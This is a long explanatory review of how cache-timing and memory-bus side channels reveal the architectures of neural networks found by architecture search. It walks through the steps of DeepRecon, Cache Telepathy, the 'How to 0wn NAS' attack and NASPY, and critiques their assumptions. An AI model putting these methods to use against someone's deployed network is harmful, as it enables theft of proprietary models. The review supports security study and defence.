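# Recovering searched neural architectures through side channels, and what it means for model secrecy

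## Searched architectures and how a running network reveals them

A neural network consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and the connections between them, and the weights are the numbers learned in training. Engineers used to design architectures by hand. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates this by having a program choose a design from a defined set of candidates. Some early searches used thousands of GPU-days, and *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy et al., 2020) reports that companies keep designs found this way as trade secrets.

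A network's architecture can leak even when its files are locked away. Running the network takes memory, time and power and emits electromagnetic radiation, and all of these vary with the shape of its layers. Security researchers call these effects side channels. Since about 2018, several groups have tested how much of a hidden architecture an observer can work out from side channels alone.

### How a search produces a network

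NAS goes back to the late 1980s, but *Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey by White, Safari and colleagues, dates the wide interest in it to a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. The survey divides a search into a search space (all the architectures the program may choose), a search strategy (how it picks candidates) and a performance estimate (how it scores a candidate, ideally without training it to the end). The program looks for the architecture *a* that minimises the validation loss L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) is the set of weights that minimises the training loss of *a*. Each candidate needs its own weights before the program can score it properly, so a search takes much more computation than training a single network.

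Search spaces contain anywhere from a few thousand candidates to more than 10^20. In the most popular kind, the search program designs only one or two small cells, which are repeated in a fixed layout to form the whole network.

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a space small enough to draw in words, and *From Regression to Inference* (2026) still uses it as a test bed. The cell has four nodes; call them A, B, C and D. Each node holds a stack of feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network computes from an image. An edge runs from every node to every later one, six edges in all, and each edge carries one of five options:

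- a 3×3 convolution, which slides a small filter over the map and takes a weighted sum at each position
- a 1×1 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling, which replaces each small window by its average
- a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged
- "zeroize", which deletes the edge

Five options on six edges make 5^6 = 15,625 possible cells.

In one of them, A feeds B through a 3×3 convolution and C through average pooling, and no edge connects B to C. D sums the outputs of a skip connection from A, a 1×1 convolution of B and a 3×3 convolution of C. The cell therefore has five active operations, arranged as two branches and a shortcut. Dong and Yang's skeleton has three stages, with 16, 32 and then 64 channels (parallel feature maps), and a standard block between stages halves the image size. Each stage stacks the chosen cell five times, so 15 copies of it make up most of the network.

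*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) described a search strategy that many later papers build on. The strategy puts all eight candidate operations on every edge at once and gives each a learnable score, which a softmax function turns into a mixing proportion. Gradient descent alternates between adjusting the scores on validation data and the weights on training data. At the end, each intermediate node keeps its two strongest incoming operations. A DARTS cell has seven nodes: two input nodes that hold the outputs of the two preceding cells, four intermediate nodes, and an output node that joins those four together. The search designs a normal cell, which preserves the image size, and a reduction cell, which halves it.

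The DARTS operations include separable and dilated convolutions. An ordinary 3×3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 channels needs 3×3×64×64 = 36,864 multiplications per position. A separable convolution first applies a separate 3×3 filter to each channel (the depthwise step), which takes 576 multiplications, and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution, which takes 4,096, for a total of 4,672. A dilated convolution spaces out the points that the filter samples. *AutoDispNet* (2019) gives a dilation factor of 2 for the DARTS operations, so a 3×3 filter still has nine weights per channel but spans a 5×5 patch.

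### What the secret consists of

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) lists what an attacker would have to recover: the number of layers and the type of each; the connections between them, including shortcuts and branches; the sizes within each layer (the number of neurons, or the number, width and stride of the filters); and the activation function that follows each layer. Hong and colleagues add the preprocessing, which turns raw data into input the network can use. In some systems, much of the ingenuity is in the preprocessing. The malware detector MalConv, for instance, splits every byte of a program file into two halves before the first convolution.

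The weights are a separate secret and contain far more information than the architecture. White and colleagues put the DARTS search space at about 10^18 architectures, so an attacker who knows the space needs only roughly 60 bits to identify one. The network that Liu and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 3.3 million weights, or more than 100 million bits at 32 bits each.

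According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same gap, earlier work has extracted architectures from physical leakage, but full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions remains an open problem. The paper's simulated attacker read the leakage without noise, yet 200,000 traces (time-ordered records that an observer collects) did not yield even a working approximation of ResNet-18, a standard network with 21 layers by the paper's count.

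A thief who has the architecture without the weights must still train it. The difficulty depends on the thief's data and computing power, but the DARTS procedure suggests it need not be great. Liu and colleagues discard the weights from the search and train the chosen design from scratch, and a cell they found on CIFAR-10 also worked on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

### One convolution, from framework to processor

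In a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels and 64 filters, applied to a 32×32 feature map, is one entry in the computational graph. The graph records which operations feed into which others. The framework works through it and calls one layer operation after another. At this level, the order and type of the calls depend on the architecture.

The framework relies on a matrix library whose most heavily tuned routine is general matrix multiplication (GEMM), so a common implementation rewrites the convolution as a matrix multiplication. As Yan and colleagues explain, the software copies each 3×3×64 patch of the input into a column of 576 numbers and lays out each filter as a row of 576. If a border of zeros keeps the output at 32×32, there are 1,024 patches, and the layer becomes a 64×576 matrix times a 576×1,024 matrix. The 64 is the number of filters,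 the 1,024 is the number of output positions, and the 576 is the input depth times the filter area. An observer who learns the 576, and knows from the previous layer that the depth is 64, can compute the filter width as √(576/64) = 3. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) work through the same calculation in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of such attacks.

GEMM cuts the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used code and data, and loops over the blocks. The number of rounds along a dimension is its length divided by the block length, rounded up. With a block length of 256, the inner dimension of 576 takes three rounds. A 5×5 filter would make that dimension 1,600 and take seven rounds, and a 1×1 filter would make it 64 and take one. Block lengths are public constants in open-source libraries, so an attacker can work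 out the dimensions by counting and timing the rounds. But Yan and colleagues can give only a range of values for a dimension shorter than two blocks, as in the 1×1 case.

On the processor, the rounds become code fetches, memory reads and writes, and fluctuations in power. According to Qaiss and colleagues, matrix multiplication (GEMM) takes up most of a network's running time and so largely determines its physical leakage. Other operations leave weaker traces. Pooling and skip connections don't call GEMM, so an observer has to infer them from gaps and changes in size. Yan and colleagues could not distinguish a pooling layer from a convolution with a stride of two, because both shrink the next map in the same way. A skip connection does leave a hint where it rejoins the main path, because the extra addition lengthens the pause before the next multiplication.

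None of this depends on the input image. A network performs the same multiplications in the same order on every image, and only the numbers differ. Hong and colleagues therefore collected a single trace from one full run of their victim network. Sparsity-aware networks, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack on, are an exception. They save time by skipping multiplications by zero, so their timing varies with the input. A single trace is also noisy, so it is enough only if the attacker can filter out the noise or has a reconstruction method that tolerates it.

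### Two ways of watching

Flush+Reload is a cache technique that detects whether another program has just used a shared piece of code. Programs that use the same library on one machine often share a single copy of it in memory. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits a moment, and times how long it takes to load again. The load is fast if the victim has used the code in the meantime, which brings it back into the cache, and slow otherwise. By repeating this many times, the attacker records when the matrix routine was active, but never sees the weights or images. A related technique, Prime+Probe, works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks what the victim has pushed out.

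Bus snooping means recording the addresses that pass between processor and memory, and it requires physical access to the machine. Encrypting the data does not prevent it, because the attacker needs only the addresses. *NASPY* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule that if one layer writes its result to an address and a later layer reads from that address, the first feeds the second. In the four-node cell above, the 3×3 convolution, the pooling and the final addition at D would each read from the address that holds A. The read by the addition reveals the skip connection, which would not appear in a list of matrix multiplications.

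### Where the attacker stands

A paying customer of an online service can send inputs, read the answers and measure how long they take, but cannot observe the individual layers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats such querying as a different class of attack from side channels.

A co-located attacker runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim, for example in a rented virtual machine in the same cloud, without access to the victim's files. This makes Flush+Reload possible if attacker and victim share library code. Both Yan and colleagues and Hong and colleagues treat co-location as realistic because earlier work achieved it in commercial clouds. They did not have to achieve it themselves, so their results show what leaks after placement but not how often placement succeeds. Hong and colleagues also need attacker and victim to use the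 same version of the same framework, while Lou and colleagues need only a common underlying matrix library.

Someone with physical access can attach a recorder to the memory bus or a probe to the power line, or place an antenna near the chip. Mohammadi and colleagues point to smart cameras, drones and other devices that leave the owner's possession. Lou and colleagues call the co-located position "remote" and the physical one "local", which can mislead because both involve the victim's own machine.

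### When a reconstruction counts as correct

Lou and colleagues distinguish fidelity extraction, which recovers the victim's exact architecture, from accuracy extraction, which recovers any architecture that trains to similar accuracy. Accuracy extraction is enough for an attacker who only wants a good product, so a reconstruction with visible mistakes may still be a successful theft.

For fidelity, researchers need a measure of distance. The operation error rate (OER) compares sequences:

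OER = D(y′, y) / |y|

Here y is the true sequence of operations, y′ is the recovered one, and |y| is the length of the true one. D is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The cell above has the sequence 3×3 convolution, average pooling, skip, 1×1 convolution, 3×3 convolution. If the attacker mistakes the 1×1 convolution for a 3×3, one substitution repairs the error, so the OER is 1/5 = 0.2. If the attacker misses the skip connection, the OER is also 0.2, even though the recovered network lacks the shortcut.

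The OER ignores how operations are connected, so a low OER alone doesn't show that an attacker has recovered the whole architecture. An attacker could recover all five operations in the right order but attach the 1×1 convolution to C and the last 3×3 convolution to B, instead of the other way round. The OER would be zero even though the architecture was wrong. Graph edit distance detects this error by counting the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns the recovered graph into the true one. Here the distance is two, because two edges carry the wrong operation. Hong and colleagues report graph edit distance together with the summed error in the layer sizes.

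### Why searched networks are harder

Early attacks relied on a known design as a template. Yan and colleagues cut the possible architectures for VGG, a standard hand-designed family, from more than 10^35 to 16, but they knew the family in advance, and VGG is a plain chain of layers. Hong and colleagues object that such attacks can recover only variants of generic designs. A searched architecture has no closely related published design to use as a template.

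A searched network's connections are also less regular than a chain's. Each layer in a chain feeds the next, so the order of execution shows how the layers are connected. Each intermediate node in a DARTS cell takes input from two earlier nodes, but the processor still runs the operations one at a time, so many different graphs can produce the same sequence.

The depthwise step of a separable convolution can trigger a separate matrix multiplication for every channel. In a toy network that Hong and colleagues traced, an ordinary convolution produced one multiplication and a depthwise convolution with ten channels produced ten. An attacker who assumes one multiplication per layer would count ten layers there, but recognising the repetition reveals the number of channels. Dilation is hard to detect because it spreads out the sampling points without changing the number of weights or, with suitable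 padding, the dimensions of the matrices. The attacker therefore has to find the difference in finer timing patterns.

NAS also helps the attacker, because cells repeat, there are few operations to choose from, and a known search space serves as a kind of template. That help may shrink. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a new search space for each task. An owner who kept such a space private would leave the attacker with less information, though nobody appears to have tested this. Search spaces also differ in how much wiring the attacker has to guess. Hong and colleagues reconstructed the CPU version of ProxylessNAS without error, but its search space is among the simpler ones. White and colleagues class it as chain-structured, with the choice limited mainly to filter sizes and layer widths.

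## A case reconstructed by rules

The first two cache attacks on neural networks, both from 2018, could recover only members of known design families. In 2020 Hong and colleagues loosened that restriction and reported reconstructing a searched network without error. Their method lists the graphs that could have produced a trace and eliminates those that break a rule, without using machine learning.

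### Two attacks that needed a family

Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) describe an attack called DeepRecon in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache Side-Channel Attacks*. They used Flush+Reload to record which layer operations TensorFlow called while a victim network ran. From each recording they counted eight things, including convolutions, fully connected layers, pooling layers, merges of two branches and ReLU activations (which set negative numbers to zero).

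The researchers tested the attack on 13 well-known networks. The true counts for VGG-19 add up to 62, and the average counts from ten runs were off by 1.1 in total. For ResNet-50, which has shortcuts and about 170 countable items, the averages were off by 2.3. Averaging makes the attack look a little more accurate than it is, because an overcount in one run can cancel an undercount in another. The researchers looked for a pattern in the errors so that an attacker could filter them out, but the errors occurred in different places in every run.

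DeepRecon does not recover layer sizes. A convolution with 64 filters leaves the same entry as one with 512. To turn the sequence into an architecture, Hong and colleagues relied on the standard building blocks of VGG and ResNet. In ResNet-50, four convolutions before a merge indicate one kind of block and three indicate the other. The sequence of blocks pointed to ResNet-50, whose layer sizes are published. They also trained decision trees on 650 recordings to name the victim network. The best tree identified all 13 networks correctly and the average accuracy was 90 per cent, but such a classifier can only name networks it was trained on.

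Cache Telepathy, the attack by Yan and colleagues, recovers sizes instead, by counting and timing the rounds of each matrix multiplication. Where the count gives only a range, they narrow it using the neighbouring layers. For one layer of ResNet-50, they could place the inner dimension of the matrices only between 68 and 384. This dimension must equal the number of filters in the previous layer, which they had measured as about 118, times the square of the filter width. A width of 1 gives 118, which fits, and a width of 2 gives 472, which is too large, so the filter must be 1×1.

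The table gives the number of architectures left after the attack, for two matrix libraries (OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL) and two cache techniques.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

The last figure is so large because MKL multiplies small matrices in a simpler loop, which Prime+Probe could not track. Even 512 candidates are a lot for an attacker who has to train each one to find the right one. Yan and colleagues assume two GPU-days per candidate, so training all 512 would take 1,024 GPU-days, or about $74,000 at the cloud prices they cite.

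The counts in the table assume a lot of prior knowledge about the target, although Yan and colleagues state that their attacker has none. The starting figure for VGG-16 covers only its five distinct layers, whereas the figure of more than 10^35 in their 2018 preprint covers all 16. Each of the five has 32 possible filter counts, all multiples of 64, and 11 possible filter widths, which makes 352 options per layer and 352^5 ≈ 5.4 × 10^12 combinations. To recover the whole network, an attacker must also know how the five layers repeat.

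A searched network breaks these assumptions. It has no published blocks for DeepRecon to match against. Its channel counts need not be multiples of 64. The ProxylessNAS-CPU block discussed below has layers with 24, 144 and 32 channels, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 would get all of them wrong. Its wiring is also new. Cache Telepathy identifies shortcuts by a longer pause between multiplications, but this test failed in the last two of ResNet-50's four kinds of module, where the matrices are small and the pauses short.

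### From a raw recording to a clean trace

DeepRecon reveals the types of a network's layers, and Cache Telepathy reveals their sizes. The attack in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020) collects both kinds of evidence at once by recording the layer operations that the framework calls and the matrix multiplications during each call.

The attacker needs to share a machine with the victim only while recording one run of the network. Beforehand, the attacker studies the open-source framework and runs many layer configurations on similar hardware, building a lookup table of how long each takes and how many matrix operations it triggers. Afterwards, the attacker cleans the recording, generates candidate graphs and eliminates the ones that do not fit.

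Hong and colleagues illustrate the cleaning with ToyNet, the six-operation network mentioned earlier. An ordinary convolution turns a 32×32 colour image into ten channels, which then go through a depthwise convolution. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel, follows each convolution. An activation follows the second normalisation, and a shortcut carries the output of the first normalisation to a final addition.

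The attacker checks the cache repeatedly, so a long operation can appear several times in the raw recording of this network. The attacker merges entries that are close together in time, then counts the matrix multiplications within each layer. Subtracting each starting time from the next gives the duration. The timestamps that Hong and colleagues print for ToyNet give the following results.

| Operation | Duration (million cycles) | Matrix multiplications |
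|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 2.000 | 1 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.370 | 0 |
| Depthwise convolution | 3.668 | 10 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.612 | 0 |
| Activation | 0.390 | 0 |
| Addition | not measurable | 0 |

The addition has no duration because nothing follows it.

### Generating the candidates

The clean trace shows the order of the operations but not how they connect. An addition needs two inputs, and the trace does not show where the second comes from. In ToyNet, the shortcut might start at the image, after the ordinary convolution, after the normalisation, or later. Hong and colleagues count ten possible graphs for this network.

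Their algorithm starts from the last operation in the trace and works backwards. It connects an operation with one input to the operation just before it. When it meets an operation with two inputs, such as an addition or an element-by-element multiplication, it divides the earlier operations into two branches in every permitted way and repeats the procedure on each branch. The permitted divisions are limited because the processor finishes one branch before it begins the other and then combines them, as Hong and colleagues explain in an April 2020 blog post.

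The attacker next works out the dimensions of the data at every point in each candidate, starting from the input. Both inputs to an addition must have the same dimensions. In ToyNet, this rules out a shortcut from the image, which has three channels, because the other input to the addition has ten. A shortcut that starts just before the first normalisation instead of just after it remains possible, because normalisation leaves the dimensions unchanged. Timing does not distinguish these two graphs either, since both perform the same operations in the same order. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of ToyNet's ten graphs survive, but these rules alone would leave more than one.

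### What the timings contribute

Hong and colleagues find the size of each layer from its computation time, which they say is proportional to the number of multiplications. They illustrate this with ToyNet's two convolutions, but the arithmetic suggests the opposite.

The paper's text gives the ordinary convolution a filter width of 3, but its printed code gives a width of 1. For each output position, the layer performs 3×3×3×10 = 270 multiplications at width 3 and 3×10 = 30 at width 1. The depthwise convolution applies a single 1×1 filter to each of its ten channels, so it performs 10. That is a twenty-seventh of the ordinary layer's multiplications if the width is 3, or a third if it is 1, yet the depthwise layer takes 1.8 times as long, probably because it makes ten separate calls to the matrix library, each with a fixed overhead.

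The attack therefore relies on the lookup table rather than on proportionality. The table is useful if the same layer takes roughly the same time whenever it runs on the same kind of machine and different layers take noticeably different times. That is a weaker requirement, but it limits the attack to hardware and software that the attacker can copy. Hong and colleagues argue that cloud providers make copying easy because they offer standard machines and recommend standard frameworks.

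A single timing can still be misleading. ToyNet's two batch normalisations process data of the same size, yet one took more than twice as long as the other. The counts of matrix operations are probably steadier, but they don't always determine a layer's settings. In the paper's appendix, the counts for an ordinary convolution in a small test network fitted filter widths of both 3 and 5. In TensorFlow, they also fitted any number of output channels up to 24. The attacker needs the neighbouring layers to narrow down these possibilities.

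### MalConv

The first full test of the algorithm used MalConv, the malware detector. Researchers designed MalConv by hand, so the test shows how the algorithm handles an unfamiliar design, but not whether it can recover architectures found by NAS. MalConv splits the data in two, runs each part through its own convolution, multiplies the results element by element and pools them.

The element-by-element multiplication needs two inputs, so the network cannot be a simple chain. The backward search produced 20 candidate graphs. For the convolutions, Hong and colleagues used a table of 5,760 combinations, made from eight possible channel counts each for input and output, ten filter widths and nine strides. They then kept only the candidates that could turn an input of 8 × 2,000,000 numbers into the single number that MalConv returns. This left the correct graph with the correct set of sizes.

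An attacker can find the right sizes only if the table contains them. The filter widths in this table jump from 11 to 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 10,000, which would be strange choices for an image network. Hong and colleagues do not explain how an attacker who had never seen MalConv would know to include widths like these and omit the many values between them. The correct wiring is therefore stronger evidence than the exact sizes.

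### ProxylessNAS-CPU

ProxylessNAS-CPU is an image classifier designed by a search program to run fast on ordinary processors. It is much deeper than MalConv, so working backwards through it one operation at a time would produce far too many candidates. Hong and colleagues reduced the number by first looking for repeated blocks.

They assumed that the attacker knows the search space of MNasNet, an earlier NAS method for mobile devices, in which a block has at most nine operations. They slid windows of one to nine operations over the trace and counted how often each sequence appeared. They then discarded sequences that the search space does not allow. For instance, every convolution must be followed by batch normalisation, and an addition can come only at the end of a block. They kept the most frequent remaining sequence for each window length.

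The longest block found consists of a convolution, a depthwise convolution and another convolution, each with its normalisation, two activations in between and an addition at the end. It appeared 8 times, and the same block without the addition appeared 15 times. Connecting whole blocks instead of single operations left 180,224 candidate graphs. It also solves the problem with ToyNet's shortcut, because a shortcut can no longer start in the middle of a block.

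The paper works through one block that has no addition. The trace shows 143 matrix multiplications for the block's depthwise convolution, which suggests about 143 channels. Designers usually choose even numbers, which leaves 142 or 144. Flush+Reload sometimes misses an event, but here the missing multiplication may be the single one recorded under the activation just before the depthwise layer, since activations perform none. Adding it gives 144, though Hong and colleagues do not mention this.

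The attacker infers the remaining dimensions from the neighbouring layers. A depthwise convolution has as many output channels as input channels, so the convolution before it must produce that number and the convolution after it must accept it. The blocks already reconstructed suggest an input of 20 to 30 channels at 112×112 positions. The attacker measures about 60 cases, combining that range of channels with filter widths of 1, 3 and 5 and strides of 1 and 2, and looks for a match with the trace. In this search space, the convolution after a depthwise one always has a filter width and stride of 1, so the attacker only has to find its number of output channels. The result for this block is 24 channels in, 144 in the middle and 32 out.

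The paper does not make clear which check rules out 142. Both 142 and 144 satisfy the rule that adjacent layers must agree. Removing two channels out of 144 changes the amount of work by 1.4 per cent, far less than the variation between ToyNet's two normalisations.

This block also confirms that running time is not proportional to the number of multiplications. According to the printed timestamps, its first convolution took 17.8 million cycles and its depthwise convolution took 158.8 million. If the first convolution uses a 1×1 filter, it performs 24×144 = 3,456 multiplications per position. The depthwise convolution would perform 25×144 = 3,600 with a 5×5 filter, the widest that Hong and colleagues consider. It therefore took almost nine times as long to perform at most about 4 per cent more multiplications.

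Elimination left one of the 180,224 candidate architectures. Its graph edit distance from the true network and its summed error in layer sizes were both zero. The reconstruction took 12 CPU-hours.

### How much the attacker already knew

Hong and colleagues' claim that they reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU without knowing its architecture family is true only in a narrow sense. The attacker does not know that ProxylessNAS began its search from an enlarged version of MobileNetV2, a hand-designed family for mobile devices. But the attacker does know the MNasNet search space, which the paper's appendix defines in terms of MobileNetV2, so someone who knows the full definition also knows the family. Each block may have 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times as many filters as the corresponding MobileNetV2 block, and the number of layers in it may differ by at most one.

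The attack as described uses only some of this information, namely the list of operations, the limit of nine per block, the permitted filter widths and strides, and the rules about order. Hong and colleagues let a convolution have any number of channels, and they mention no step that compares the result with MobileNetV2. The attack is still a real advance on DeepRecon, which needed complete blocks from a known family, but a smaller one than the abstract suggests. Hong and colleagues also describe the assumption inconsistently. The paper names MNasNet's search space, while their blog post names that of NASNet, a different method.

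In the post, Hong and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the search space is public. That is true of ProxylessNAS, but if the search space were private, an attacker would have to work out the limits and rules from the trace. They think the repetition would be easy to spot, but they did not test a reconstruction without the rules.

The rules are also specific to one kind of search space. In a DARTS cell, each of the four intermediate nodes adds the outputs of two operations, so additions occur throughout the cell and not only at its end. The cell has eight operations, four additions and a final step that joins the outputs, so it would produce 13 entries in a trace even if each operation left only one. The limit of nine would split the cell, and the rule about additions would reject many of the pieces. An attacker could write new rules for DARTS, but the number of possible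 graphs would grow with every addition, and the published result doesn't indicate how many would satisfy the new rules.

Hong and colleagues also do not report how often the attack succeeds. They describe one successful reconstruction of one searched network, on one machine with an Intel Xeon E3-1245v6 workstation processor, and give no results from repeated recordings. In the DeepRecon experiments, the errors changed from run to run. The average count of merges in ResNet-50 over ten runs was 15.9 instead of 16, so at least one run missed a merge. If a recording of the searched network missed the addition at the end of a nine-operation block, the remainder would look identical to the eight-operation block that also occurs in the network. All the dimensions would still agree, and the attacker would accept a graph with a missing shortcut.

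Flush+Reload also requires the attacker and victim to share library code in memory. Virtual machines can share it through page deduplication, in which the host merges identical pages of memory. Yan and colleagues' 2018 preprint described deduplication as widespread in public clouds, but their 2020 version said that most cloud providers disable it for security reasons. Without deduplication, two rented virtual machines would hold separate copies of the library, and the attack as published would record nothing. Prime+Probe does not need shared code, but its recordings are noisier, and neither group tried it on a searched network.

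### Victims that use GPUs

In all of these experiments, the victim network ran on a CPU. Many deployed networks run on GPUs, and in an appendix Hong and colleagues argue that their attack "is not fundamentally different for GPUs". A framework usually calls the same function for a convolution on either processor, and that function then sends the computation to the CPU or GPU. The function runs on the CPU, so its code passes through the cache that the attacker watches. The attacker would need a new lookup table because the timings would differ. The appendix contains no GPU measurements.

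The argument is plausible for the order and type of the layers but much weaker for their sizes. The 143 multiplications that revealed the depthwise convolution were calls to a matrix library on the CPU, and those calls do not happen there if the GPU does the multiplying. Several of the same researchers had made this point two years earlier in the DeepRecon paper, where Hong and colleagues explain that monitoring the matrix library gives finer detail but does not carry over to hardware other than a CPU.

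CPU timings are also a doubtful substitute. PyTorch normally queues work for the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so the interval between two calls may not match the time the GPU spends on a layer. An attacker who could see only the calls would recover roughly what DeepRecon did, which was the layer types in order but not their sizes.

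## A controlled experiment with learned reconstruction

Hong and colleagues wrote their elimination rules for one search space and reported one successful run. In 2022 Lou and colleagues replaced most of the rules with a neural network, which they trained on recordings of random architectures. Their attack, NASPY, treats reconstruction as translation from a sequence of hardware events to a sequence of layer operations. They tested it on 30 searched networks, enough to report an error rate.

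*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* defines software side-channel extraction as searching a space of candidate models for the one whose side-channel pattern is closest to the victim's. The rule-based attack roughly fits that definition. NASPY instead learns to map a recording directly to operations, without listing candidates.

### The objections to rules

One of Lou and colleagues' three criticisms of the rule-based attack is that the attacker needs the victim's exact framework version, although many users run customised frameworks. NASPY needs only a common matrix library, but all the reported experiments used OpenBLAS 0.3.13 under a single version of PyTorch. They expect the method to work with Intel's MKL too, but report no test of this.

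They also object that Hong and colleagues' method needs accurate layer dimensions to identify layers and rule out connections, and these dimensions are hard to measure. NASPY avoids this by taking the connections from memory addresses, but that requires physical access to the machine. A co-located attacker who uses NASPY does not recover the connections, whereas Hong and colleagues recovered them from a cache recording alone. The older method is therefore more promising for that attacker, at least on networks that suit its rules.

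The remaining complaint is that ProxylessNAS-CPU is too small and simple to represent modern NAS. It is fair to call the network simple, since its blocks form a chain, but "small" is an odd description of a deep ImageNet classifier. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021), by four of the five NASPY researchers, goes further and claims that such attacks identify convolutions but not their types or settings. The ProxylessNAS-CPU reconstruction included both.

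The idea of translation also predates NASPY. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) applied speech-recognition methods to memory traffic. NASPY's contribution is to extend the approach to the separable and dilated convolutions that searched networks use.

### Compressing the recording

NASPY's attacker uses Flush+Reload to check every 2,000 processor cycles whether the matrix library has just loaded data for a multiplication. Each check produces a frame with three values. Two are yes-or-no entries, one for each of the two routines that load the matrices, and the third is the time since the previous check. One run of a searched network produces more than 5 million frames. At 2,000 cycles each, that is at least 10 billion cycles, or about three seconds on a 3 GHz processor.

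The true answer has only a few hundred operations, and ordinary sequence models cannot handle an input so much longer than the output. Lou and colleagues therefore delete every frame in which neither routine ran and replace the time entry in the remaining frames with the time since the last active frame. This leaves about 5,000 frames, roughly one in a thousand, and long gaps between active frames are recorded as large time values.

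Lou and colleagues then convert the times into relative intervals, so that a model trained on one machine might work on a faster or slower one. They argue that the events stay the same across machines and only the speed changes. But according to the paper's appendix, OpenBLAS chooses different block lengths for different cache sizes. A matrix dimension of 576 takes three rounds with blocks of 256 but two with blocks of 384, so the number of events can change too. They report no experiment in which they trained on one machine and attacked another.

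### Splitting operations and using the gaps

The other half of the preparation is changing the labels. Hong and colleagues' toy network showed that a depthwise convolution can trigger one multiplication per channel, so a single separable convolution fills a long stretch of the recording. Lou and colleagues replace its one label with a series of ordinary convolution labels, one for each part, and the number of parts depends on the number of channels. The model then only has to learn to recognize one small multiplication. Afterwards, the attacker merges the series back into one operation and uses the number of labels to work out the number of channels.

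Pooling and skip connections leave no frames of their own. To help identify them, Lou and colleagues add two labels, one for the long pause between operations and one for the short pause between the parts of a single operation. A separable convolution becomes "convolution, short pause, convolution, short pause" and so on, with a long pause at the end. An unusually long gap between two operations can indicate a pooling layer, and the operations on either side provide further evidence.

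The pause labels helped both models that Lou and colleagues trained. Without them, the recurrent model learned more slowly and settled at a higher error, and the transformer's errors became larger and less stable. The paper shows this only as curves. It also gives no separate error rates for pooling, skip connections or deleted edges, the operations that an attacker has the most trouble detecting.

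Dilation should be nearly as hard to detect. But DARTS applies each separable convolution twice in a row and each dilated separable convolution only once. If Lou and colleagues kept that convention when they copied the DARTS operations, their model could distinguish the two by the number of convolutions, without detecting dilation. Their list of training operations contains no pair that differs only in dilation.

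### Decoding with a recurrent network or a transformer

The recurrent model starts with a convolution layer that combines neighbouring frames. A bidirectional gated recurrent unit, a network that carries information along a sequence in both directions, then produces a probability for every label at every frame. The training data pair each recording with its list of labels but do not mark which frames belong to which label, so Lou and colleagues use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a technique common in speech recognition.

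CTC adds a "blank" label. A path assigns one label or a blank to every frame, and turning a path into an answer takes two steps: merge neighbouring copies of the same label, then delete the blanks. With C for a convolution and a dash for a blank, the paths C C – and – C – both give a single convolution, while C – C gives two. The probability of an answer is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

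P(y | x) = Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t)

Here x is the recording, y is a sequence of labels, π runs over every path that reduces to y, and p_t(π_t) is the probability the model assigns to the path's label at frame t.

Suppose a recording has three frames and the model gives C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to the blank. The most probable single path is C, blank, C, at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and it gives two convolutions. But six paths give one convolution, and their probabilities add up to 0.688, so one convolution is the better answer. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the true sequence. Trying every sequence on a real recording would take too long, so the decoder uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial sequences as it moves through the frames.

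CTC merges repeated labels unless something separates them, and a separable convolution consists of repeated labels. The short-pause labels separate them even where the model outputs no blank. These short-pause labels probably help to count channels as well as to find the boundaries between operations, though Lou and colleagues mention only the boundaries.

The transformer's encoder converts the whole recording into an internal representation, and its decoder then produces one operation at a time, taking into account the ones before it. The encoder compares every frame with every other, which for 5,000 frames means 25 million pairs. Lou and colleagues attribute the transformer's weaker results to the length of the recordings.

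Both models are small enough for an attacker to train. The recurrent one has 0.96 million parameters and took 6.25 hours to train on one V100 GPU, and the transformer has 1.87 million and took 20.41 hours. Collecting thousands of labelled recordings on a machine like the victim's would probably take more effort than training either model.

### The test networks and the error rates

Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks with the overall layout of NAS-Bench-201, but replaced that benchmark's small cell with DARTS-style cells of eight operations each. The operations also come from DARTS: skip, zeroize, two sizes of separable convolution, two sizes of dilated separable convolution, and average and max pooling. They trained on recordings from 80 per cent of the networks and used the other 20 per cent for validation, including choosing the best model size.

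The final test used ten networks from each of three search programs run on CIFAR-10: DARTS, GDAS (a faster relative of DARTS) and TE-NAS, which ranks candidates without training them. The table gives the operation error rate (OER) for each group. The last column is the unweighted mean of the three test figures.

| | Validation | DARTS | GDAS | TE-NAS | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
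| Recurrent model | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Transformer | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.120 |

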